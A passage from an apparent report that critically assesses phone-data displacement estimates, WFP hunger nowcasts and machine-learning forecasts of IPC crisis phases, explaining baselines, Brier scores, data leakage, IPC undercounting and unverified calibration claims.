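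Google revised Flu Trends again in 2013 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. Meanwhile, *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* used Flu Trends in its forecasts only to fill in the last few weeks, for which CDC figures were missing or likely to change.

### From phone records to a number of people

Estimates of displacement are rarely checked weekly in this way. Researchers use phone companies' records of which tower carried each call, with names and numbers removed, to estimate how many people left a disaster area and where they went.

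Wilson, zu Erbach-Schoenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data*, estimated displacement after the Nepal earthquake of 2015. They treated the location of the tower that carried a phone's last call of the day as the place where its owner spent the night, and the place where a phone spent most nights between January and early April as home. They then counted the phones whose usual location changed after the earthquake. Because many people in Nepal move around in normal times, the researchers subtracted the movement they had measured in the week before the earthquake to estimate the movement above normal.

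*Using mobile phone data to map evacuation and displacement* instead defines normal phone counts with a forecast computed before the 2016–17 earthquakes in central Italy, and compares counts after the earthquakes with that forecast.

Finally, researchers use the number of phones that moved to estimate how many people moved. If a company has 31 active phones for every 100 residents, each phone represents about 3.2 people. This assumes that people without phones moved in the same way as people with them. Comparisons between events depend less on that assumption. *Mobile phone data reveal the effects of violence on internal displacement* (Tai, Mehra and Blumenstock, 2022) used Afghan phone records to compare types of violence and found that high-casualty events and violence involving Islamic State displaced the most people.

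### Two earthquakes

In *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements*, Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues (2011) used records of 1.9 million SIM cards from Digicel, Haiti's largest phone company, to track movements after the earthquake of 12 January 2010. About 810,000 of the cards were in the capital, Port-au-Prince, on the day of the earthquake, when the city had about 2.6 million people. By 31 January, an estimated 630,000 people had left and not returned, while 120,000 had come in. The net loss was about 20 per cent of the city's population.

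Haiti's civil protection agency, largely by counting buses and ships, estimated that about 511,000 people had left by 17 February, compared with 580,000 estimated from phone data. The two sources disagreed much more about where people had gone. In two provinces, Sud and Ouest, the agency's figure was lower than the number of SIM cards that had moved there, even before any scaling up. The official figures for those provinces were therefore too low, unless many people carried several Digicel cards.

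In a later UN Population Fund survey of 2,500 households in the capital, the places people said they had gone to were similar to those in the phone records.

The survey can be used to check the phone estimate of where people went, but not of how many were away. It counted people who had left the city at some point by September, even briefly, and couldn't include households that had never come back. The phone estimate of 630,000 is for people away on one particular day. Because of these differences, it means little that both figures come to about 24 per cent, the survey's of people in the surveyed households and the phone estimate's of the city's population.

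Responders could not have had the same estimate in January, because Bengtsson and colleagues included only SIM cards that made a call between mid-May and mid-June. This excluded cards that had been lost or destroyed, but nobody can apply that filter in the first weeks of a disaster. According to Wilson and colleagues, the first analyses reached responders four months after the earthquake. When cholera broke out in October, the team sent out figures on movement from the affected area within 12 hours of receiving the data, though it had no survey to compare them with. Despite rumours of a mass departure, the phone data showed no increase in the number of people leaving.

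The analysts were much faster in Nepal. Flowminder, a foundation that works with phone data, had signed an agreement with the phone company Ncell six months before the earthquake of 25 April 2015. It got the data within six days and had its first results on day nine. From the records of 12 million phones, Wilson and colleagues estimated that 390,000 more people than normal had left the Kathmandu Valley. By late July, at most 15 per cent of displaced people in any affected district were still away, assuming that those whose phones had gone silent returned at the same rate as everyone else.

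The published check on the Nepal figures is weaker than the one in Haiti. Wilson and colleagues scaled their phone counts for the period before the earthquake and found that they closely matched census populations. But the scaling factors came from population maps that draw on the census, so some agreement was inevitable. The match is also little evidence that the phone data measured movement after the earthquake correctly. The researchers were still planning comparisons with surveys when they published.

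### War in Ukraine and a typhoon in the Philippines

*Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data* (Leasure, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) estimated displacement after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. It used the audience counts that Facebook offers to advertisers, which give the number of active users in each region by age and sex. The team divided the current number of users by the share of the population that had been active on Facebook on 25 February, the day after the invasion began. They then adjusted the regional estimates to add up to the pre-war population minus the refugees who had left.

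The Facebook data gave an estimate of 5.3 million people displaced from their home region by 14 March. At about the same time, the UN raised its official estimate from 1.6 million to 6.48 million. Telephone surveys of 2,000 people by the International Organization for Migration (IOM) broadly agreed with the Facebook estimate at national level. The Facebook figure should be somewhat lower than a full count, because it leaves out people who moved within their region and offsets arrivals against departures. The agreement was important for donors deciding how much to give, because two quite different methods put the total at several times the old official figure.

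The regional estimates were much less reliable. On 12 March, the Facebook counts for Luhansk and Donetsk fell to zero, presumably because power or networks had failed. Using those zeros would have implied that everyone had left, and the adjustment to a fixed national total would have added the missing people to other regions as apparent new arrivals. The team avoided this by using the 11 March counts from then on, so its estimates couldn't reflect later movements in two of the regions with the heaviest fighting.

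In Kherson, the method estimated that 528,000 people, about half the population, had left by 14 May and that 522,000 of them were back three days later. Leasure and colleagues suggest that Russian roadblocks turned people back, which is possible, but a network outage of a few days would look much the same in the data.

*Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (Iradukunda, Rowe and Pietrostefani, 2025) applied an adapted version of the same method to phone locations recorded by apps. The data covered 25 million devices, but only 6 million appeared both before and after the invasion. The resulting estimates rose and fell with the IOM and Facebook figures. The Facebook figures are not a fully independent check, because both studies used the same UN refugee counts and nearly the same formula.

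The app data suggested that just over 2 million people had returned home by late August, far fewer than the 6 million in IOM's survey. Iradukunda and colleagues tried two ways of counting returns. They rejected the one closer to IOM's definition because it showed returns falling over the summer, which they considered unrealistic. They may have been right, but if a method is chosen because its results look plausible, their plausibility can't then be used as evidence that the method is accurate. They also had no comparable figures to test the method in the smallest districts, where it offers the most detail.

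*Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (Idzalika, Muztahid and Prasojo, 2026) estimates displacement from Aparri, a Philippine municipality of about 69,000 people, after Super Typhoon Nando in September 2025. Two days after landfall, phone data put 6.5 per cent of residents outside the municipality. The government counted 10,663 displaced people, or 15.5 per cent. The phone method counts only people who have crossed into another municipality, while the official count also includes those in evacuation centres within Aparri. That difference probably explains much of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

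The estimate of 6.5 per cent had a range of 5.6 to 7.4 per cent, which reflects normal daily variation among the phones that were still visible. But 14.2 per cent of phones were silent that day, and if all their owners had left, the true figure would be 20.7 per cent. Four days later, with more phones silent, the upper limit was 31 per cent. An agency that saw only the narrow range would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

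Commuters can also inflate the estimates, because a simple method counts someone who lives in Aparri and works in the next town as displaced every weekday. Idzalika and colleagues did not count commuters as displaced on weekdays if they were in either their home or work town, which lowered the estimate by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. This correction may also leave out some people who were displaced. The corrected rate rose from 6.4 per cent on the first Friday to 9.4 per cent on the Saturday, when the correction no longer applied. About 40 per cent of the commuters it had covered on Fridays were still in their work town the next day, and some of them may have been sheltering there.

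### People missing from the data

Suppose a city has 100,000 people, half of them better off and half poorer. In the better-off half, 60 per cent have phones, compared with 20 per cent in the poorer half. An earthquake destroys mostly poor housing, so 10 per cent of the better-off half and 40 per cent of the poorer half leave.

| | Better-off half | Poorer half | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
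| Phones | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| People who leave | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Phones that leave | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |

Each phone is counted as 2.5 people, so the estimate is 17,500, which is 30 per cent below the 25,000 who left. If the better-off had left instead, perhaps because they had cars and relatives elsewhere, the estimate for the same 25,000 people would be 32,500. The direction of the error depends on who flees, which the agency is also trying to find out.

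Lost towers cause a different error, which can make estimates too low or too high depending on the method. Suppose now that rich and poor people are equally likely to own phones, and 25,000 people leave the city, taking 10,000 phones. Towers then fail, cutting off 6,000 of the phones that left and 2,000 of those that stayed. An analyst who follows individual phones, as in Haiti, sees only 4,000 in new places and estimates that 10,000 people have left. An analyst who compares the number of active users in the city before and after, as with the Facebook data, sees a drop of 12,000 and estimates that 30,000 have left.

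Corrections for unequal phone ownership work only if researchers know who is missing, and this varies by source. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of phone location data with the 2020 census in 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Facebook covered small and large municipalities about equally well. A commercial dataset that pools many apps had far fewer users, and they were concentrated in larger, richer and better-connected places. In both sources, but especially the pooled one, neighbouring municipalities tended to have similar errors, so an agency can't assume that errors will cancel out when it adds up the municipalities in a region. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025), a study of the ten largest US cities, also found bias everywhere, though its form differed from place to place.

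These comparisons are from normal times, and within hours a disaster can change who appears in the data. Leaving people out also does more harm when they have to enrol by phone to receive cash, as in Nigeria's Kogi State, because anyone without a phone may get nothing.

### Hunger between surveys

WFP needs to know how many people are short of food in places where surveyors visit only once or twice a year. To fill the gaps, its researchers built models that estimate the share of people in each province or similar area who have insufficient food consumption, and the share who use severe "coping" measures, such as skipping meals, borrowing food, or having adults eat less so that children can eat. The food consumption measure counts how many days in the past week a household ate each type of food, with more weight for more nutritious types.

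The researchers trained the models on surveys conducted up to July 2021, in 78 countries for food consumption and 41 for coping. The inputs include food prices, inflation, exchange rates, national income, undernourishment, rainfall, vegetation, killings of civilians and, where available, the last survey result. The researchers tested the models on the last two months of data, which they had held back, and published the results in 2022. The table gives the share of the variation between areas and dates that each set of inputs explained.

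| Inputs | Food consumption | Coping |
|---|---|---|
| Last survey only | 51% | 45% |
| Last survey and all other data | 81% | 73% |
| All other data, no earlier survey | 74% | 61% |
| National income and undernourishment only | up to 66% | up to 39% |
| Weather and vegetation only | 14% | 37% |

With all inputs, the models' average error was 7 percentage points for food consumption and 8 for coping. They were clearly more accurate than the simplest alternative, assuming that nothing has changed since the last survey.

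However, much of that success comes from distinguishing poorer countries from less poor ones. For food consumption, annual figures for national income and undernourishment alone explain most of what the models can explain without an earlier survey, but these figures can't show whether a province got worse last month. The training and test data also covered many of the same countries. The 74 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well the models would do in a country that had never had a survey, and the researchers advise caution in such places.

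The test may also have been easier than it looks, because WFP's survey figures may overlap. In Nigeria and Chad, WFP surveys households continuously by phone and reports rolling 90-day averages, according to *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (2026). If the 2021 data used similar periods, every figure in a two-month test would share some interviews with figures in the training data.

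A rolling average is also slow to show a shock. If the share of people short of food jumped from 20 to 50 per cent overnight, the 90-day average would be only 30 per cent a month later. A nowcast that detected the jump at once would look wrong when compared with that average.

The researchers then ran the models for August and September 2021 and compared the results with WFP's phone surveys. The estimates were within 5 percentage points of the survey in 44 per cent of cases for food consumption and 37 per cent for coping. WFP rates the share of people with insufficient food consumption as very high when it exceeds 40 per cent. In 7.7 per cent of cases, the model put this share below 40 per cent when the survey put it above, and the two differed by more than 5 points. The opposite error, by the same margin, occurred in 2.1 per cent of cases, so the model was almost four times as likely to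 miss a very high level as to report one wrongly. Errors were also more likely when the inputs were unusual compared with the training data, as they often would be in a severe new crisis.

The phone surveys are not a perfect benchmark either. WFP reweights the answers to account for people it can't reach by phone, but this works only if households without phones resemble otherwise similar households that have them. The researchers recommend using a worrying nowcast as a reason to send surveyors, not as a basis for immediate decisions. That is a sensible use for a model with these errors, and it requires much less accuracy than deciding whether to release money.

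WFP has since changed its public hunger map. An earlier version covered 94 countries and used machine learning where survey data were limited or missing, according to WFP's *About HungerMapLIVE*. In April 2026 WFP launched a new version that covers more than 50 countries and adds AI-assisted forecasts for places the agency designates as hunger hotspots. The new map draws on government-validated statistics, IPC classifications, economic and farming data, and the work of over 300 analysts, according to UN Geneva's *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026).

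The 2021 accuracy figures don't measure the accuracy of this new map, because the mix of countries and inputs is different. According to WFP's *Estimating the number of people in acute food insecurity* (2025), the agency bases its totals of acutely hungry people on IPC and equivalent assessments and fills gaps with other recognised ones. Anyone comparing a nowcast with a number on the map therefore first needs to know where that number came from.

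### Old surveys and new satellite images in Malawi

A project in southern Malawi tested predictions within one part of one country, without the differences between countries that helped WFP's models. Interviewers visited about 4,500 rural households in 180 areas every month between 2020 and 2023, and researchers matched the answers with satellite data on rainfall, vegetation, heat and night-time lights. According to the World Bank's *Timely decisions to fight human capital shocks*, satellite data alone predicted poorly which villages were short of food, and some models gave nearly the same estimate for every village.

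Adding a survey of the same villages from six months earlier greatly improved the estimates. The combined models explained about two-thirds of the variation in food consumption and about half of the variation in a separate hunger measure. Illness and children leaving school remained hard to predict. The World Bank gives no score for the old survey alone, so it's unclear how much the satellite data added. The old survey might predict well by itself, because villages that were hungry six months earlier may still be hungry.

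The World Bank recommends a 10-to-15-minute survey of perhaps 100 to 300 communities every month or two, combined with free satellite data. It also advises testing a model with the same data delay it will have in use. If survey results take three months to reach an agency, a test that gives the model last week's results will overstate its accuracy. The same precaution applies to models that predict future hunger.

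### From one crisis to the next

For displacement, the survey in Haiti is the best of these checks because it didn't use phone records and still placed people in similar provinces. This agreement makes it more likely that phone data will correctly show where people go after another sudden disaster, at least where phones are common and the network recovers within days. It is much weaker evidence that phone data can show the total number of people displaced, or track displacement in a war in which one side cuts the internet. *The effects of mobile health on emergency care*, a systematic review, graded the Haiti study's evidence "very low", probably because it is a single observational study.

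Even a very large number of phones doesn't make up for studying only one crisis, because estimates for a hundred districts may all depend on the same phone company, population map and damaged network. If the estimates are 30 per cent too low in one district, they are likely to be too low in the next one as well. Conditions in the published cases may also have suited the method better than average, since researchers can study a disaster this way only if a company shares its data and enough of the network survives.

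Digital estimates that once matched surveys can also become less accurate within the same country, as phones get cheaper, customers switch companies and apps change the data they collect. Changes to Google's search engine probably had a similar effect on Flu Trends. A small survey in the new crisis can therefore be more useful than a large one from the last. In the city where 25 per cent of people had left but phone data showed 17.5 per cent, a simple random sample of 400 people would usually give a figure within about 4 percentage points of the true one. That would be enough to reveal the error, provided the interviewers could also find the people who had left.

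## Hunger forecasts tested on past data

Researchers can check a nowcast as soon as the next survey arrives, but they must wait at least nine months to check a forecast that looks nine months ahead. Most therefore start with a back-test, in which they build a model on older data and score its forecasts against newer data they held back. This can produce thousands of results in a day. How much those results show about the model's skill depends on which other forecasts it is compared with, and some commonly used ones are very easy to beat.

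### Building and testing a model

Most hunger models use one record for each district in each month. The model usually predicts whether the district will be in IPC phase 3 or worse some months later. The predictors may include rainfall, vegetation, food prices, deaths in fighting and the district's last known phase. In training, an algorithm searches older records for combinations of predictors that tended to come before a crisis. Researchers then run the model on newer records and compare its forecasts with the phases that analysts later assigned.

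The test data must come from later months than the training data. A district that was in crisis in March and May was almost certainly in crisis in April, so a model trained on March and May would predict April easily. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) avoided this by testing on four months at a time and training only on the months before. They then moved the four-month window forward and repeated the process. They also chose each model's settings using only the earlier months, because picking the settings that did best on the test months would inflate the score.

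The dataset has 83 predictors for 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, and the forecasts look three, six and nine months ahead. The phases being predicted are available for far fewer countries. IPC and Cadre Harmonisé phases cover 49 of them, starting in 2017, and those of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) cover 28, starting in 2011. Even in those countries, most months have no assessment. The country-by-country results cover 34 countries for the IPC and 22 for FEWS NET, so the study tests hunger forecasts in fewer than 80 countries.

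### The forecast to beat

Hunger usually changes slowly, so a good simple forecast, called the persistence baseline, is that every district will stay in its last known phase. Suppose 40 of 100 districts are in crisis, and over the next three months five of them recover while five others fall into crisis. The baseline is right about 90 districts without satellite data or machine learning, but it misses all five new crises. Accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that is also right about 90 districts but catches all five.

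According to Food Tank's *Seeing the Signs* (2025), a model in use in Somalia and Yemen captures past crises with "about 80 percent accuracy". That figure means little without a baseline. In the FEWS NET records that Machefer and colleagues used for testing, Yemeni districts were in crisis 96 per cent of the time, so forecasting a crisis in every district every month would have been right 96 per cent of the time and captured every crisis.

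Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On the forecastability of food insecurity*, used WFP's daily phone surveys to forecast the share of people with insufficient food consumption, up to 30 days ahead, in parts of Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen. They compared their model with persistence, a forecast that assumes the latest level will stay the same. At 30 days, the model explained 72 per cent of the variation in Yemen, compared with 65 per cent for persistence, and 47 per cent in Syria, compared with 31 per cent. In the other four countries, it did worse than persistence at every horizon.

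Those four countries each had less than half as much training data as Yemen, and Foini and colleagues conclude that longer records would help. They may well be right, but they acknowledge that the countries also differ in other ways, and six countries are too few to separate the two explanations. Their one-day forecasts for Yemen and Syria explained 99 per cent of the variation, but so did persistence, which simply repeats the last observed value.

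### Scores for probabilities

Accuracy works only for yes-or-no forecasts. For probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with a crisis counted as 1 and no crisis as 0. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the crisis comes and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't.

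The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model ranks districts by risk. If an agency raises an alarm only for districts with a probability above 90 per cent, most alarms may be right, but it will probably miss many crises. As it lowers the threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking it is roughly the base rate, because a random group of districts will contain about that share of crises. An area of 0.5 is therefore very good where 5 per cent of districts are in crisis, but no better than chance where half are.

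### How much the 2026 models add

By this second score, the models that Machefer and colleagues tested did well at forecasting phase 3 or worse. The best was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Three months ahead, it scored 0.91 for IPC phases and 0.89 for FEWS NET phases, compared with 0.42 and 0.26 for random rankings. Across the models and settings tested, the gain over random rankings was 15 to 50 percentage points for IPC phases.

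A random ranking is a much weaker baseline than persistence, which assumes no change. Machefer and colleagues couldn't compute a precision-recall area for persistence because it gives only a yes or a no, but they could compare accuracy. TabPFN was correct for about 87 per cent of IPC records and persistence for about 84 per cent. For FEWS NET, both were correct for about 90 per cent. HistXGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and which the researchers used for the rest of their analysis, was correct for 87 per cent of FEWS NET records, slightly worse than persistence.

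The Brier score makes the models look better than this, partly because persistence gives every district either a 0 or a 100 per cent chance of crisis, so each error gets the maximum penalty. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. If persistence is wrong 16 per cent of the time, a forecaster could instead give an 84 per cent chance of crisis to every district now in crisis and a 16 per cent chance to the rest. This requires no new data except a past error rate, and it lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.13. The table applies the same calculation to each test. "Areas that changed" are those whose crisis status varied over time.

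| Test, three months ahead | Persistence, yes or no | Persistence with its error rate admitted | HistXGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC, all areas | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| IPC, areas that changed | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| FEWS NET, all areas | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| FEWS NET, areas that changed | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

TabPFN still does better than the baseline in every row, but by 0.01 to 0.03 instead of 0.02 to 0.10. HistXGBoost does worse than the baseline in both FEWS NET rows. So the models add some information beyond the last known phase, but much less than the headline comparison suggests.

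These models may be more useful where there is no recent phase to carry forward. Removing the last known phase from the predictors lowered scores on the fuller dataset by no more than 7 percentage points. An agency could use such a model for a district that analysts haven't been able to assess, much as WFP uses its nowcasts.

The scores also hardly fell between three and nine months ahead. This helps planners, but it suggests that the models rely mostly on conditions that change little in nine months, such as poverty and long wars. A model that detected approaching shocks would normally do better at three months than at nine. Machefer and colleagues also trained HistXGBoost on records from before 2023 and tested it on the next 17 months without retraining. Its precision-recall scores were 0.80 for the IPC and 0.72 for FEWS NET, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 when they pooled the results of the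 moving four-month tests.

Instead of using the 2026 study's models, an agency could assume that current conditions will persist, or use the projections that analysts at the IPC and FEWS NET publish three to six months ahead. The study did not compare its models with those projections.

### Emergencies and new crises

Machefer and colleagues also tried to forecast two rarer outcomes, emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and escalations (when a district enters a crisis or an existing crisis deepens). Only the models for phase 3 or worse scored above 0.5, and the researchers dropped the other two targets after their first experiment. They attribute the low scores to the rarity of the events. In a typical test window, 1 to 4 per cent of records were emergencies and 2 to 5 per cent were escalations, so the models had few examples to train on.

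That first experiment left out the last known phase. Adding it would probably help predict emergencies, since many of them last for months, but it would help less with escalations, which require predicting a change. The study gives no reliable forecast of which districts are about to get worse. This is a serious gap for anticipatory action, because agencies need that forecast, whereas they can tell without a model that a district in crisis for three years will probably be in crisis next quarter.

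*Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (2021), an older paper, reported far more hopeful results. It counted mentions of the causes of hunger in news articles and added them to a model with the usual predictors. The combined model predicted 47 of the 48 crisis outbreaks that reached phase 4 or 5, compared with 26 for the model without news. News reports may help because journalists often notice trouble before it shows up in statistics. But these figures measure only recall, and a donor would also need to know the number of false alarms. The paper also defined an outbreak differently, requiring at least two consecutive periods in phase 3 or worse. Success in one region may not carry over to another. For example, Busker's (2024) model for the Horn of Africa performed poorly in crop-farming areas.

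### Why Afghanistan scored both 0.96 and 0.40

HistXGBoost's precision-recall score for Afghanistan was 0.963 with IPC phases and 0.404 with FEWS NET phases. Machefer and colleagues attribute the gap to the base rate, the share of test records in crisis. That share was 90.7 per cent for IPC, whose record for Afghanistan starts in 2017 and covers years of frequent crises, and 29.3 per cent for FEWS NET, whose record goes back to calmer years. Random rankings would have scored about 0.91 with IPC and 0.29 with FEWS NET, so the model beat chance by only 0.06 with IPC and by 0.11 with FEWS NET.

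Nigeria had over 11,000 records in the IPC test, more than any other country, but the model scored only 0.429 there. Because 9.2 per cent of those records were in crisis, a chance score would be about 0.09. The model beat that by 0.34, a much bigger margin than in Afghanistan. Across countries, scores rose with the share of records in crisis, and this relationship was closer for the IPC than for FEWS NET.

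The base rate doesn't fully explain the scores, since Nigeria had an even lower base rate with FEWS NET phases but scored 0.691. Another way to judge the model is to compare its Brier score with that of a forecaster who always gives a probability equal to the share of records in crisis. The last column below shows that forecaster's Brier score.

| Country and classification | Share in crisis | Precision-recall score | Model's Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
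|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, IPC | 90.7% | 0.963 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Afghanistan, FEWS NET | 29.3% | 0.404 | 0.290 | 0.207 |
| Nigeria, IPC | 9.2% | 0.429 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| Nigeria, FEWS NET | 6.5% | 0.691 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Kenya, FEWS NET | 9.1% | 0.807 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| All countries, IPC | 40.0% | 0.885 | 0.109 | 0.240 |
| All countries, FEWS NET | 25.6% | 0.876 | 0.094 | 0.190 |

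The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses a share that nobody knows until the period is over. Even so, it is striking that it beats the model in both Afghan tests and one of the Nigerian tests, while the model wins easily when all countries are pooled. Much of the model's skill in the pooled figures must come from distinguishing between countries such as Yemen and Burundi, which aid agencies can already do. Kenya is better evidence for the method, since the model did well there despite a low base rate.

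### Information from the future

A back-test is fair only if the model uses only information that a forecaster would have had on the day. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge one case in their economic data where later information got in, a problem called "leakage". They filled gaps and rescaled prices using the whole record instead of only the months before each forecast. If a price was missing in April but known in March and June, they drew a straight line between the two. The April figure therefore depended partly on June's, which would help a model forecasting in April for July.

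They expect the effect to be minor because the gaps are short and prices move smoothly. That is plausible, but the food price level was the most important predictor in their models, so the test would be worth rerunning without the leak. Their index of past disasters may contain another leak, since it counts events up to the end of 2019 for every year in the dataset. A test on 2015 would then include floods and droughts that hadn't happened yet.

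### Good predictors and causes

Machefer and colleagues also asked which predictors the models relied on and which ones actually make a crisis more likely. For the first question, they used a method called SHAP, which divides each forecast among the predictors that produced it. For the second, they compared months when a predictor was unusually bad for a given place with other months in the same place. They adjusted for the country, the time of year and other factors that could affect both the predictor and hunger. These are some of the results for IPC phases:

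| Predictor | Importance in the forecasts | Effect of a bad month on the chance of crisis three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | No clear effect |
| INFORM Risk Index, a yearly country score | 2.05 | Impossible to estimate |
| Low annual rainfall | 1.63 | +1.9 percentage points |
| Sudden rise in food prices | 0.59 | +1.0 |
| Conflict events, ACLED database | 0.35 | +1.7 |
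| Conflict events, UCDP database | 0.16 | +4.9 |

The predictor that mattered least to the forecasts has the largest effect. Some fragile districts have expensive food year after year and are often in crisis, so the price level helps a model identify them. That doesn't mean high prices caused the latest crisis, or that lowering them would end one. The INFORM index, by contrast, changes so little within a country that there are hardly any bad months to compare with good ones.

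An agency that treated the importance column as a list of priorities would put food prices first and fighting last. It might subsidise food where prices have always been high and neglect a district where fighting broke out last month. The ranking still helps explain a forecast, and a forecast can help an agency choose where to send aid even if none of its predictors causes hunger.

The causal estimates are also uncertain. An unmeasured factor that made both the bad month and the crisis about 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely could fully explain the IPC effects. With FEWS NET phases, the effect of conflict remained, but the effects of low rainfall and price rises were no longer clear. Machefer and colleagues call these shocks "actionable", which overstates what an aid agency can do. It can respond to fighting or drought but can rarely prevent either, and estimates of the harm from fighting don't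 show how much food or cash would help afterwards.

### What the models are predicting

All these scores count the official phase as correct, though it is partly a judgement. The phases are also coarse. An area where 20 per cent of people are in phase 4 or worse gets the same label as one where 85 per cent are. *Inside the black box*, which examined 1,849 IPC assessments in 15 countries, found that the household indicators behind them, such as how varied people's diets are and whether they go to bed hungry, often disagree. Nearly all the assessments followed the IPC's rules, but the rules allow a wide range of conclusions from the same evidence. Working groups also weighted the indicators differently from place to place, and sometimes in the same place at different times.

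Some of the same researchers then tested for a consistent bias and found evidence that working groups understate hunger (Lentz, Baylis and colleagues, 2025, *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*). In nearly 10,000 assessments, the groups put 46 per cent more areas at about 15 per cent, just below the 20 per cent line for phase 3, than a smooth distribution would predict, and fewer than expected just above the line. The researchers also interviewed more than 20 officials and analysts, who commonly suspected that working groups exaggerate hunger to attract money.

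For the 1,849 assessments with household data, the average of the indicators implied 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse. The working groups had counted 226.9 million, which would mean they missed more than one in five. The bunching around the line accounted for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the shortfall. The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Baylis suggests that groups undercount when in doubt because they fear being accused of exaggerating.

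A simple average of the indicators can also be wrong. Working groups may know that one indicator misleads in their country, or that aid is already on the way. Lentz and colleagues found the same pattern whichever indicator they left out, which makes a misleading indicator a less likely explanation. They could check the role of aid only in Afghanistan, where they couldn't rule it out. They found no undercount at phase 4 or worse.

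A back-test can therefore penalise a model for a correct forecast. Suppose household data show 24 per cent of a district's people in phase 3 or worse, but the working group settles on 15 per cent. The back-test would count a forecast of crisis there as a false alarm, while a model that had learned to reproduce the group's caution would be scored as correct.

Past aid also affects the record. If a drought district stayed in phase 2 because food arrived in time, a model trained on that record may underestimate the danger of a similar drought after a budget cut. Hope Michelson, another of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that if assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong", because the aid they prompt prevents the crisis.

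One way to avoid this problem is to forecast something that people measure directly. Tadesse, Ferguson and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting acute childhood malnutrition in Kenya using machine learning*, used monthly records from over 17,000 health facilities to forecast the share of children with acute malnutrition in each sub-county. Six months ahead, their model scored 0.86 on a ranking measure where chance is 0.5. An average of recent months, which is close to the method Kenya's health ministry uses now, scored 0.73. The model reached 0.86 using only past malnutrition rates, and adding other clinic data didn't improve the score. However, clinic records leave out children whose families can't reach a clinic. Results elsewhere have been worse. *High-frequency Monitoring Enables Machine Learning–based Forecasting of Acute Child Malnutrition* describes the skill of such models so far as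 low and tests whether more frequent measurement would improve it.

Budget cuts are making automated forecasts more attractive as a cheap replacement for analysts, according to WorldPop, a population research group. In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026), including Machefer, argue for selective use under expert oversight. Analysts are also needed for a practical reason, because models of IPC phases have to be trained and checked on new phases that analysts assign.

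### Probabilities that nobody has checked

An agency that pays when the forecast chance of a crisis passes 40 per cent needs to know that crises occur in about 40 per cent of the cases given that probability. A good (low) Brier score doesn't guarantee this calibration. Where one district in ten is in crisis, a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero scores 0.10, and one who always gives 10 per cent scores 0.09. The scores are almost the same, but only the second forecaster is calibrated. Machefer and colleagues report Brier scores as their measure of calibration, and say that work with aid agencies is still needed to ensure the outputs are well calibrated.

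Northflow Technologies, a Norwegian company, launched CERES in March 2026. Each week, the system gives probabilities that each of 43 countries will reach phase 3, 4 or 5 within 90 days. The C stands for "calibrated", but its creator, Tom Pedersen, acknowledges in *CERES* that calibration is a goal he hasn't yet demonstrated. He set the weights on rainfall, conflict, prices and the other inputs himself, after reading the literature and studying 87 past cases. The system also gives a range around each probability, which accounts for small errors in the inputs but not for errors in the weights.

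Pedersen ran CERES on four severe crises, in Somalia, South Sudan, Ethiopia and Yemen. Its Brier score was 0.0066, compared with 0.0494 for persistence. He calls the test a sanity check, since he already knew about these crises when he set the weights. The test also included no country that escaped a crisis, so a system that gave every country a 100 per cent chance of crisis would have received a perfect score of zero.

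He also reports a ranking score of 0.84 on about 17 of the 87 cases, with a margin of error from 0.63 to 1.00. He describes this as consistent with chance, but a chance score would be 0.5, which is below that range. The more serious problem is that he had already used those cases to help choose the weights.

Pedersen can show calibration only with a long record of forecasts and outcomes. He has committed to publishing every forecast and its result in a record that nobody can edit later, which is valuable, especially from a company that sells subscriptions to its forecasts. He plans to compare probabilities with outcomes once there are 500 results, by March 2027. At 43 countries a week, CERES produces 500 forecasts in 12 weeks. Few countries change phase in that time, so those 500 results would provide little more evidence than 43 independent ones.

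## The dispute over the accuracy of Google's flood forecasts

Flood forecasts can be checked against river gauges, which give a firmer record of what happened than hunger analysts usually have. Even so, two groups of researchers scored the same Google flood estimates against gauge records and reached very different conclusions. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported that Google's model was more reliable than GloFAS, the European system behind the Bangladesh flood plan. *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same estimates under stricter rules and found that 93 per cent of the alarms for ten-year floods were false. Most of the gap comes from how much water each study counts as a flood and how many days early or late an alarm can be and still count as correct.

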